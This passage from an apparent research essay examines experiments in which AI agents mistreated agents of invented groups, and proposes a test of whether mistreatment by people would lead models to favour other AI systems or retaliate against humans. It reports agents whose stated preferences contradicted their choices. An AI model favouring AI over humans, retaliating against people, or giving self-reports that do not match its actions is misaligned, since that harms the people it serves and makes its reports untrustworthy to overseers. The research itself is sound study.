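The agents' reports often disagreed with their choices, which is the strongest reason to think that they were only describing an identity. Astra reported a stronger identity without favouring unfamiliar members, and many agents that denied wanting to leave paid to do so. A social identity should connect what people say about their group with how they treat its members, even though people are inconsistent too. The reports and choices agreed better after a betrayal, when the agents had direct evidence from the log of how individual members had behaved.

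Chen's data could more directly test the rejection-identification hypothesis's claim that identifying with a group protects well-being. If the agents' reports fit this claim, the persecuted agents whose rating of their own group rose most should also have reported the smallest fall in mood. Without this correlation, the models would not have reproduced the human pattern even in words, though finding it would not prove that any agent felt better.

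### Mistreatment as an AI system

In Chen's experiments, AI agents mistreated other AI agents as members of invented groups. The results therefore cannot show whether models would identify more with other AI systems if people mistreated them for being AI. Complaints about humans on Moltbook do not answer this either, since people may have written many of them or prompted agents to write them.

An experimenter could test whether mistreatment strengthens group identity by giving agents the same series of losses with different explanations. In one log, people would take credit for the agents' work because "it was only an AI". In another, the losses would result from mistakes in the work. In a third, people would take credit for human freelancers' work as well. The agents would then rate AI systems and humans separately and divide some of their own points between an unfamiliar agent and an unfamiliar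 person. If only the first log increased giving to the agent, attributing the losses to group membership would matter. If that log only reduced giving to the person, the effect would be closer to retaliation.

Such a test would also involve a group that the model cannot leave, whereas many of Chen's agents left theirs. A model remains an AI system whichever persona it adopts. In people, mistreatment should strengthen group identity most when members cannot leave the group.
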